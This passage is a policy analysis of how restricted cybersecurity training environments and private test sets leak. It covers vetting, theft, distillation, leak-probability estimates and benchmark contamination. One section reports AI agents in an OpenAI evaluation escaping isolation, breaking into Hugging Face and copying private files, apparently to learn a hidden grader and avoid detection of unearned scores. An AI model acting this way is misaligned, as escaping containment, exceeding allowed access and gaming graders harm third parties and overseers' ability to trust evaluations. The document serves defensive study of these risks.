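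An environment is harder to place on this scale because it has no skill of its own. Lbath and colleagues found that the same tasks can help one model a great deal and another hardly at all. A custodian would therefore have to train several models in the environment, rate the results, and repeat this as better models appeared. The dangerous contents are easier to rate directly, for example by how close each trigger is to a usable attack.

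*Asymmetry by Design* ranks defenders by how much others depend on them and how well they could use and protect a powerful tool. Operating system makers, large security vendors and some government agencies score high on both. Operators of power grids and water systems are just as important but may lack the staff, so the proposal gives them priority along with extra support. Independent security researchers come next, because one skilled person's findings can protect many users.

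Even the strictest approach has to give defenders some benefit. For example, a government could keep a very capable attacking system to itself and use it to test other organisations' networks. A hospital would learn how the system got in without receiving the system itself. A custodian could do the same with an agent trained in a restricted environment.

The think tank also warns against restricting too much, because if a hostile state develops or steals a similar system, defenders who have never faced one will be unprepared. This argument is strongest for capabilities that attackers are likely to get soon anyway, and weaker for the details of a particular undisclosed flaw, which an attacker might never find.

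### Confining the attackers and releasing the defenders

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should train strong attacking agents. Many attackers care more about total profit than any one victim, so an agent that usually fails can still be profitable if each attempt is cheap enough. Defenders therefore need to identify, on a large scale, the weaknesses such agents would exploit.

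Under the plan, the developer first tests each version of an attacking agent and assigns it to a tier that determines where it may run. The agent then works only in an audited cyber range, a faithful copy of real systems with limited tools, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and no uncontrolled connection to the internet. Finally, the developer turns the agent's findings into regression tests, suggested patches and training for separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. The developer releases these defensive agents to the public.

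An attacking agent on the range might discover several ways to trigger the mruby compiler flaw. The developer would use the agent's records to train a repair agent that corrects the compiler instead of adding a check where the crash appears. The developer would share the repair agent with maintainers but not the attacking agent.

Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether the separation holds. Heldt and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because two of their systems differed far more at attack than at repair. But the released agents would find and explain flaws, which is also how an attack begins. A regression test can also contain the input that triggers the flaw, so the developer would have to withhold some of the defensive outputs until a fix was released.

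Zhuo and colleagues say access controls fail once models are widely available, since attackers can use open-weight models, steal restricted ones or build their own. Yet their own plan depends on an access control, the wall around the range. The two positions are consistent if the aim is only to avoid giving attackers something better than they already have. But the models available to attackers improve quickly. When the paper appeared in February 2026, it listed the best score on CyberGym as 28.9 percent. By October, Xiaomi had published a model that scored 94.0 percent on a corrected version. Confining an agent that could only trigger known flaws would now achieve very little, but it would still be worth confining one that could take over a hospital's network unaided.

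Zhuo and colleagues concede that it would be hard to teach agents expert hacking, partly because good data on complex attacks is scarce, and harder still to limit the skill to responsible researchers. They also consider the objection that attackers will find agents too unreliable, and reply that criminals have often adopted crude tools once they became cheap.

### Who gets left out

The three precedents differ in who decides which defenders qualify. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* leaves membership decisions to the company's "sole discretion". IBBIS uses an expert committee and explains its refusals. Bugcrowd makes the decision itself, as the seller. All three have an interest in the outcome, but a company's is most obvious when an applicant competes with it or could pay it a lot of money. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests having an independent body vet applicants, both to avoid this conflict of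 interest and because such a body may know more about security.

The criteria exclude many people who need help. Volunteers who maintain mruby could not join Microsoft's programme even if they wrote excellent protections, because they sell no commercial security product. National teams that respond to cyber incidents may not qualify either. Microsoft's separate programme for them provides lists of known safe files and malicious web addresses, but not the same early guidance.

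Small firms, schools and town councils may be eligible in principle but unable to provide the audits, certificates and monitoring that a custodian asks for. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that restricted access can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and names water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities as frequent targets with few resources. But some of its selection criteria, such as market share and investment in AI, would favour organisations that are already well protected.

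Defenders in poorer countries face both obstacles and may also be rejected because of where they are, since the proposal calls for developers to consider an applicant's location and ties to hostile states. Microsoft puts firms that must report flaws to a government in a lower tier because a government that learns of a flaw early could exploit it. But the rule treats all such firms alike, including those that only want to protect local hospitals. NTI's *AIxBio*, which introduces the framework by Carter and Butchello, says security has to be balanced against fair access. That principle is sound, but it doesn't settle how a reviewer should treat an honest applicant from a country the custodian distrusts.

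A common reply is that most of these people don't need the environment themselves. A school will never train a model, and it benefits more if its antivirus vendor uses the environment to train one. Microsoft's programme works this way, with a limited number of partners protecting a much larger number of customers. The reply is convincing for organisations that already have a capable vendor. But sharing with vendors does little for a council that can't afford one, or for volunteer maintainers, whose code many vendors use but whom no vendor is paid to help.

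Maintainers are probably the easiest group to add. A custodian can check that someone controls a project, without a certificate or audit, by asking them to make a small change to its official code. It could then share only the tasks about that project. The mruby developers, for example, would learn about flaws in mruby, which they need to know about anyway, and would get no exploits for other people's software. Hosted repair tools could help maintainers who lack the time or hardware to run the tasks themselves.

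### When an approved laboratory sells its model

Suppose a custodian approves a single commercial AI laboratory, which trains a model in the environment and sells it to millions of people. The files are still restricted, so customers do not receive the graders, the recorded attempts or the exact trigger for an undisclosed flaw. This matters a great deal to users of the flawed software. But the customers, none of whom the custodian has vetted, can use whatever general skill the model acquired.

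The laboratory can reply that it controls its own product and can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and reserve the strongest cyber abilities for approved customers. *Asymmetry by Design* describes such a system, in which major security vendors get nearly everything, smaller trusted firms get some of the restricted abilities, and the public gets a model with safeguards against dual-use work. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that safeguards can stop a determined attacker, who can hide an attack in a series of harmless-looking steps. The laboratory also gives up control of the model if it publishes the weights.

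Another defence is that selling the model spreads the benefit. SiliconANGLE describes Bugcrowd's customers as the laboratories whose models security teams will eventually use. This argument is good for patching tasks, because a custodian might reasonably want the trained model to reach as many people as possible. It is much weaker for tasks that reward full exploitation, because most of the model's buyers have no defensive use for that skill and a few would misuse it.

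So approving a laboratory that sells to the public can restrict who sees an environment's contents but do little to restrict the skill models learn from it. A custodian who wants to restrict the skill too can add conditions on the model. For exploitation tasks, the licence might require the laboratory to name every model it trains on them, keep those models' weights private and offer exploit writing only to vetted customers. The laboratory would have to report on its own compliance, since the custodian cannot see its training runs.

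Hosted training would let the custodian see the runs, but the custodian would still hand over a model with the exploitation skill at the end. To keep that skill out of general sale, the custodian would also have to keep the trained model and give defenders only its results, such as a list of the flaws it found in their own systems.

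## How restricted environments leak

A restricted environment can leak in four ways. An approved recipient can pass it on. Someone can steal it from the custodian, a recipient or a supplier. An AI agent can break in to get it while trying to pass a test. And a model trained in the environment can spread the skills it learned there, even if the files stay secret. The documented cases mostly involve exploit code, attack tools and private test files, which are the parts a custodian would most want to protect.

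### Approved recipients

In 2011 an Italian researcher, Luigi Auriemma, found a serious flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, the Windows feature for controlling a computer over a network. He sold his proof-of-concept code to a Hewlett-Packard programme that buys flaws and reports them to the software's maker. Microsoft gave the details to its MAPP partners under a non-disclosure agreement, then released a patch on 13 March 2012. Two days later, code that crashed unpatched computers was public. eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* traces that code to a Chinese-language forum.

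*Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (Redmondmag, 2012) explained that the timing suggested an insider leak, because nobody had published the code before. Writing for Microsoft in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) confirmed that the code's details appeared to match the information partners had received. But Auriemma, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft itself had also held the material. Auriemma denied any involvement, and a Hewlett-Packard manager said he was certain the leak had not come from his programme.

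Microsoft took seven weeks to name the source of the leak. On 3 May, Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*, announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the programme. Microsoft also tightened its controls. According to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*, Microsoft would not explain how it traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done, so outsiders can't tell whether DPTech leaked the code deliberately or through carelessness.

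In the 2025 case, a leak is only suspected. Attackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within a company. According to ProPublica, Microsoft said Chinese hackers were exploiting the flaws as early as 7 July. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, then a stronger one after the hackers got around the first. Some MAPP partners receive details up to five days before a patch, so an attack on 7 July is consistent with a leak, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves.

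Microsoft investigated whether a leak had led to the attacks and cut back Chinese companies' access that same month, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported. It did not name a leaker. According to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025), firms required to report flaws to their governments have since received written descriptions without exploit code.

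Microsoft could impose this limit without proving that anyone had leaked. The custodian of a training environment would find it harder to do the same. A vendor can still write a detection rule from a good description, although it takes longer, but a repair grader doesn't work without the trigger. Expulsion would also be less effective. DPTech lost access to future notices, and the ones it already had soon lost their value, but an expelled laboratory would keep an environment that it could train on for years.

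### Theft from the custodian or a supplier

On 8 December 2020, the US security company FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the attack tools it used to test its customers' defences. FireEye had spent 15 years building the collection, which ranged from simple scripts to whole frameworks for running an attack. None of the tools exploited an undisclosed flaw, and FireEye had already published many of them.

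The intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for Several Months in FireEye's Network*. FireEye found them in late November because someone followed up a minor alert that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes. The employee said the phone wasn't theirs. Mandia (2021) told the US Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that more than 100 staff then worked on the investigation almost around the clock. They eventually traced the break-in to an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which FireEye used.

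FireEye assumed the thief might use or publish the tools. It released more than 500 countermeasures, including detection rules, along with a list of known flaws that organisations should patch first. By February 2021 it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the stolen tools.

The custodian of a stolen environment could warn the maintainers of every program in it that has an unfixed flaw, and publish detection rules for the stored exploits. But a model trained on the environment can write new attack code each time, so there is no fixed file for a rule to match.

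Suppliers are attractive targets because they hold material from several laboratories. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach in April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI models.

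The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how the attack spread. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a tool developers use to scan software for security problems. This gave the group the login details of a maintainer of the LiteLLM library. On 27 March it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from any computer that ran them. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes.

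Finding out what data had left Mercor took much longer. Lapsus$, another criminal group, claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code. According to unconfirmed reports, this included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

In May TeamPCP claimed to have stolen 450 code repositories, including training data, from the French AI company Mistral, and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. According to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), Mistral confirmed a breach through contaminated development software but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Neither Mercor nor Mistral confirmed that a training environment was stolen, but their breaches show that outsiders can get into the companies that would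 hold one.

### AI agents trying to pass a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for non-public material related to *ExploitGym*, a public benchmark. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from the internet, but they got out and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have files related to their tasks.

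The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with *ExploitGym* or CyberGym, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded two private CyberGym files (16 and 731 megabytes), took four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models.

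Some private material did end up in a public place. One agent uploaded an encrypted copy of the 16-megabyte file to a public Hugging Face dataset, and the encryption would have stopped most strangers from reading it. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI mentions no encryption in that case.

OpenAI (2026) first described the intrusion as an attempt to get test solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, reviewed the agents' records and reached a different conclusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the secret text that counts as proof of success, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, in case it could detect that they hadn't earned the text. About 700 agents took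 part.

This matters for a custodian who plans to publish the tasks and keep the grader private. Access to a hidden grader would greatly help an agent trying to get a high score without doing the work. Agents probably have the most reason to seek that access on tasks that seem impossible. According to Forlini, 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22 percent.

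Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. It had missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when an alert led its staff to unexpected activity by agents in an *ExploitGym* run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

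Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the research model and related models, and locked away their weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that safety filters on commercial AI models blocked the company's analysis of the attack records because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers, and other custodians could face the same obstacle.

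Checking who applicants are and what they want the material for would not have prevented this leak. OpenAI would pass almost any custodian's vetting, and nobody there intended to take the files. Custodians therefore also have to ask how applicants contain their agents.

### Skills that leave in a trained model

A trained model's skill can spread in ways other than public sale. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole skill, and the laboratory can't monitor or shut off the stolen copy. A customer can copy part of the skill through distillation, by recording the model's outputs and training another model on them.

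Imitating a stronger model can work well for repair. In the CyberForge experiment, it brought Gemma-4-31B close to the stronger model's score, even though Gemma had not gone through whatever training made that model good at repair.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three rival Chinese companies of distilling Claude by exchanging more than 16 million messages with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They mainly wanted reasoning, coding and tool use, which automated repair also depends on. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria, so it was extracting a grader as well as examples.

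By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba campaign, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. The seven also included Xiaomi, which published the security tasks described earlier. Some of them had bought records of other users' conversations from resellers.

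It is hard to say how long such campaigns usually go unnoticed. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that had begun by the first week of July.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic also uses it to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted technique and treats the accusations as part of a political campaign. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to the fake accounts and violations of terms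 of use. A bigger gap is that the number of messages doesn't show how much skill the rivals gained. Anthropic's February list of targets also didn't include cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. Such limits probably protect a repair skill less well, because a customer who pays for a repair has to see the finished patch and usually the commands that led to it.

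A campaign to copy one narrow skill could also need little traffic. If each of the 880 recorded repairs that improved CyberForge's smaller model took 50 exchanges, the total would be 44,000, or less than 0.3 percent of the traffic Anthropic reported in February. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests, but a few hundred repairs could look like the work of an ordinary software company. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying other people's conversations is even harder to stop.

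### The chance of at least one leak

Each additional copy of the files adds some risk. Suppose *n* recipients each have a probability *p* of leaking their copy in a given year, and one recipient's leak doesn't affect the chance of another's. The probability that all of them keep it safe is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows the value of *p* for training environments. Counting known leaks would underestimate it, because some leaks are never discovered. The table uses 2 percent as an illustration. For periods longer than a year, the exponent is *n* multiplied by the number of years.

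| Recipients | One year | Three years | Five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 45% | 84% | 95% |

In practice, some recipients are more careful than others. A recipient with a 20 percent yearly risk of leaking the environment adds about as much risk as 11 recipients with a 2 percent risk each, so removing the least careful recipient can help more than reducing the number of recipients without regard to how careful they are.

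The assumption of independence is also doubtful because recipients use the same software. CyberScoop reports that spies used SolarWinds to get into nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. If the entire 2 percent risk came from one library that all 30 recipients used, they would all leak together or not at all, and the yearly chance of a leak would be 2 percent instead of 45. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of a first leak, and it does not show that many copies might escape at once.

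It can also understate the risk. An attacker who wants a particular environment will look for the recipient with the weakest security and, after failing there, try the next. And the formula leaves out the custodian's own copy. If that copy has a yearly probability *q* of leaking, independently of the others, the total becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

With *q* at 5 percent, the total risk is about 14 percent for five recipients and about 48 percent for 30. The risk is still 5 percent with no recipients, so a custodian can't make up for poor security by turning applicants away.

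### Which countermeasures close which route

| Measure | Recipient passes it on | Theft | Agents under test | Skill leaves in a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked copies | Deter and help trace the leak | Show whose copy the thief took | Show whose copy the agent took | No effect |
| Hosted use | Closes it for the files | Leaves one main target | Helps only if the grader is on a separate system | Closes public sale only if the custodian keeps the model |
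| Fewer recipients | Reduces it | Reduces it, except at the custodian | Reduces it if fewer agents and copies exist | Reduces it only if fewer models go on sale |
| Expiry of sensitive parts | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No effect on a skill already learned |

The custodian marks copies by giving each recipient a slightly different version. For the mruby package, it could rename variables in the triggering program or add a harmless line to the grader. If a copy later appears on a forum, the differences identify its source. In 2012, a mark might have shown within hours whether the code came from Auriemma, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft or a partner, provided that each had received a different version.

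A mark can help trace a leak only if someone finds the leaked copy, and a thief who trains a model in private never has to publish that copy. Two recipients can also compare their versions and remove the differences. Still, marking takes so little effort that a custodian has little reason to skip it, and a recipient who knows about the marks may take better care of the files.

Hosted use gives more protection because recipients never hold the files, although their agents can still copy what they read during a run. But the custodian has to run other people's agents on its own systems, perhaps close to material those agents might try to steal. The OpenAI case suggests putting the grader and any solutions on a separate system that accepts a submission and returns only a score. The custodian should also stop a run when agents behave unexpectedly, as OpenAI failed to do in June.

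Reducing the number of recipients from 30 to five lowers the illustrative yearly risk of a leak from 45 to 10 percent, but 25 defenders lose access. Granting access to separate parts of the environment would avoid some of this loss. The spread of the skill itself depends much less on the number of recipients than on whether they sell their models.

Expiry works best for material that becomes harmless by itself. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, the trigger is of little use for attacking them. If each of 30 recipients has a steady 2 percent risk of leaking a secret per year, the chance that any of them leaks it during a five-day notice period is about 0.8 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because people are most tempted to leak a secret while it is fresh. A custodian can apply the same principle by sharing tasks on unfixed flaws only when a patch is nearly ready, and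 by asking recipients to delete old trajectories, although it can't verify that they do.

These measures do little against distillation, which only the laboratory selling the model can limit. It can check who its customers are, hide the model's reasoning and watch for coordinated accounts. It can also refuse attack requests from unvetted customers, which leaves a distiller with fewer examples to copy. Refusing repair requests would defeat the purpose of the training, so a laboratory that sells a good repair model should expect competitors to learn from it.

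## Keeping test sets private while training tasks circulate

A builder who publishes training tasks can keep others private as a test set. This protects the measurement but does very little to stop an attacker from training. An attacker who can't get the 150 private CWE-bench tasks still has the 100 public ones, with their graders. At CyberForge's average cost per flaw, an attacker could plant 150 new flaws to replace the private tasks for about $40 to $60.

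### Comparing public and private scores

In the usual design, the builder makes one pool of tasks and splits it at random into a public and a private part. Developers train on the public part, and the builder tests their models on both. If S_pub and S_priv are the shares of tasks a model solves in each part, the gap is:

G = S_pub − S_priv

Because the tasks are split at random, the public and private sets are about equally hard. A model that solves 80 percent of the public tasks but 55 percent of the private ones has therefore probably memorised answers or learned tricks that work only on the public tasks.

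Small gaps mean little. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60 percent on both parts of a collection with 100 public and 150 private tasks. The standard error of the gap is:

SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/150)) ≈ 0.063

Chance alone could then produce a gap of about 12 points in either direction. The builder can learn more by comparing the gap across successive models, since an unlucky split affects all of them. If an older model had a gap of 3 points and a new one has a gap of 15, the split is unlikely to explain the change.

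A model trained on the public tasks can still show a gap near zero between its public and private scores, because good training teaches it to repair flaws in general and so raises both. Training with the reward reversed would likewise raise an attacker's model's scores on both sets, but an attacker is unlikely to submit that model for testing. Before release, a builder could train a model on the reversed public tasks and test its attack skill on the private ones.

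### How public tests stop measuring

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers screened 1,699 tasks from an older collection. AI developers came to quote scores on it in most announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

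Faulty grading was one problem. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that was not in the task description, and others checked for features that the description did not include. The faulty tasks made up 16.4 percent of the full collection, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

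The other was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the fix for one task, with the correct line numbers, from only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the official answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that and had people review the examples it published.

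The two faults made each other worse. In one task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for, so a programmer who followed the description could write a correct solution and fail. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes while working on the task. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A builder could check for leaked answers by deliberately including a few tasks with an arbitrary, unstated requirement, since a model that passes them has almost certainly seen the answers.

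OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells models that the benchmark ranks, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it flawed. OpenAI now reports scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Those tasks are also public, so contamination may become a problem there too.

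In security, a program's name alone can change a test score. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 132 flaws that became public between January 2025 and March 2026. In each, a program breaks its own rules about who may do what. For example, Graylog, a program for managing logs, let an ordinary user create an access token in an administrator's name. The team removed names, version numbers and other identifying details from the running programs and their source code. They then confirmed that a known exploit still worked on the disguised program and failed on a repaired copy. For Graylog, a hidden grader recorded a success only if one user obtained a real token belonging to another.

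The best of six agent systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11 percent of attempts. The team also tested all six on 20 of the flaws with the names and versions restored. Successes rose from 21.25 to 40.83 percent of 240 attempts. For Copyparty, a file server, they rose from two of 12 attempts to all 12.

Memorised flaws explain only part of this increase. An agent that knows a program's name can also recall how its ordinary functions work, and a real attacker or maintainer would know that too. The agents explicitly drew on knowledge of past or suspected vulnerabilities in 24.2 percent of the attempts with names. This sometimes misled them. On Gitea, a program for hosting code, Kimi K2.6 spent its run pursuing old flaws unrelated to the task. Seventeen attempts that had succeeded with the disguise failed without it. The team ran each combination only once and chose the 20 flaws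 to balance earlier successes and failures, so the increase might differ for the whole collection.

The disguise may not work for long. Yang and colleagues release a working exploit for each of the 132 flaws, so developers can train future models on the disguised programs too.

### How organisations run private tests

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, publishes totals and restricts the details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models give harmful answers when a user disguises a dangerous request with a known trick, such as role-play. The consortium's general safety test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. For the new benchmark, the team applied the tricks to 264 prompts from the practice set, so the original requests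 are public, but the disguised versions are secret.

The share of unsafe answers from eight models rose from 11.08 percent on the plain requests to 18.65 percent on the disguised ones. The team tested only open-weight models, partly because this let MLCommons control whether anyone stored its prompts. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the code for the attacks.

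The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned its own hacking challenges and later adapted others from public contests. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that contestants post their solutions online, so the solutions may be in a model's training data. Public contests do show how long each task takes people, whereas AISI has to recruit people to attempt its own challenges for comparison. AISI also wanted more realistic tests, with Windows computers, separated networks, security monitoring and false trails, so it started building private cyber ranges. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were rare because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

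One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine stages, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. The next ranges were harder, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the hardest so far, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

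*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that AISI built with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account. To succeed, it must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator of the research department's part of the network. A program can check the hash without a record of how the agent got in.

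In results AISI announced on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The range's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was there to respond to alerts, and one of Windows's protections for stored passwords was off.

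Because AISI planted no route, there was no answer key for a thief to steal or a model to memorise. But secrecy can't keep a test difficult. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*), and the models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). AISI can still use the range to show that a new model is faster or cheaper, but it needs a harder network to show that one is better at getting in than GPT-6.2 Astra.

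AISI publishes a good deal about its tests, including scores on narrower tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.

| Organisation | What it publishes | What it keeps private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLCommons | Each model's overall result; averages by type of harm and attack; scoring rules; the automatic judge's error rates | The disguised prompts, the attack code, the judge's configuration and detailed results for each model |
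| AISI | The general design of its ranges; success rates, run times and costs; known faults | The working ranges |

These results show that a model can break into a well-protected network, but they don't let readers train a model there. Developers can buy something similar, however. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, as well as custom ones, for testing AI. Practising on them is no worse than practising on old exam papers, provided that the company doesn't reuse parts of the private ranges, and there is no sign that it has.

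A comparable test in biosecurity is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to carry out laboratory work with viruses and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as potentially useful for harm as well as for research, but free of explicitly hazardous material. Keeping such questions private therefore does more to keep scores valid than to protect the public. Beam's developers ran their own model on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no image. Human experts scored 21.1 percent on those questions. Running the test themselves makes it easy for developers to test often, but whoever supplies the questions has to trust each developer to keep them out of training data.

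### How a private set wears out

Every score reveals a little about the test. Each virology question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. A random guess has one chance in 16 on the shortest questions and one in 1,024 on the longest. But if the custodian reported results question by question, a developer could work out the answer to a four-statement question in at most 16 submissions.

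Reporting only the total slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because a developer can change the answer to one question, leave the rest alone and see whether the total rises. A developer can also submit many versions of a model and advertise the luckiest. Suppose each version has a 60 percent chance on each of 150 private tasks. The standard deviation of the score is:

σ = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04

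The highest-scoring of five versions would then score about 65 percent on average, and the highest-scoring of 20 about 67 or 68 percent, even though all the versions are equally good. These figures assume that the versions' results are independent. Similar versions tend to solve the same tasks, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

The company that operates the tested model may also see the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can keep this text, which describes much of the private network. An agreement not to store the text helps, but the tester can't easily check that the developer follows it. Testers can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Theft can make a whole test set unusable at once, a risk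 raised by the OpenAI agents' search for private test files.

Private test tasks built from real flaws can become less useful even if the custodian makes no mistakes. Someone else may find and report the same flaw, and the fix, the public catalogue entry and blog posts about it can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then have seen the answer even though the test files are still secret.

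### Renewing the set

The easiest remedy is to limit submissions. A custodian might allow each developer two submissions a year, return only the total score, and publish a new score only if it beats the developer's last one by more than the margin of error. This works well for a benchmark that ranks finished models, but less well for a defender, because a security vendor improving a repair agent wants feedback every day. The vendor can use the public tasks for daily feedback and save the private test for the final version.

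Fresh tasks help against every kind of wear. A custodian with 150 private tasks could replace 50 every three months, or 200 a year, and use the 100 that stay to compare new scores with old ones. The earlier estimate allowed $80 per task for an engineer's checking, so checking a year's replacements would cost about $16,000. Planted flaws are particularly useful for new tasks because they have no public record. However, models may find planted flaws easier or harder than real ones, so a custodian should occasionally compare results on the two.

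Marker strings, such as those in Ghosh's tasks, help cooperative developers keep the tasks out of their training data. They also help detect contamination, because a model that can complete the string has probably trained on a file containing it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for these markers and password protection for published tasks. Neither measure would have fully solved the problem with SWE-bench Verified, because GPT-5.2's information about "edit_only" came from the project's release notes, where a benchmark's builder can't put a marker.

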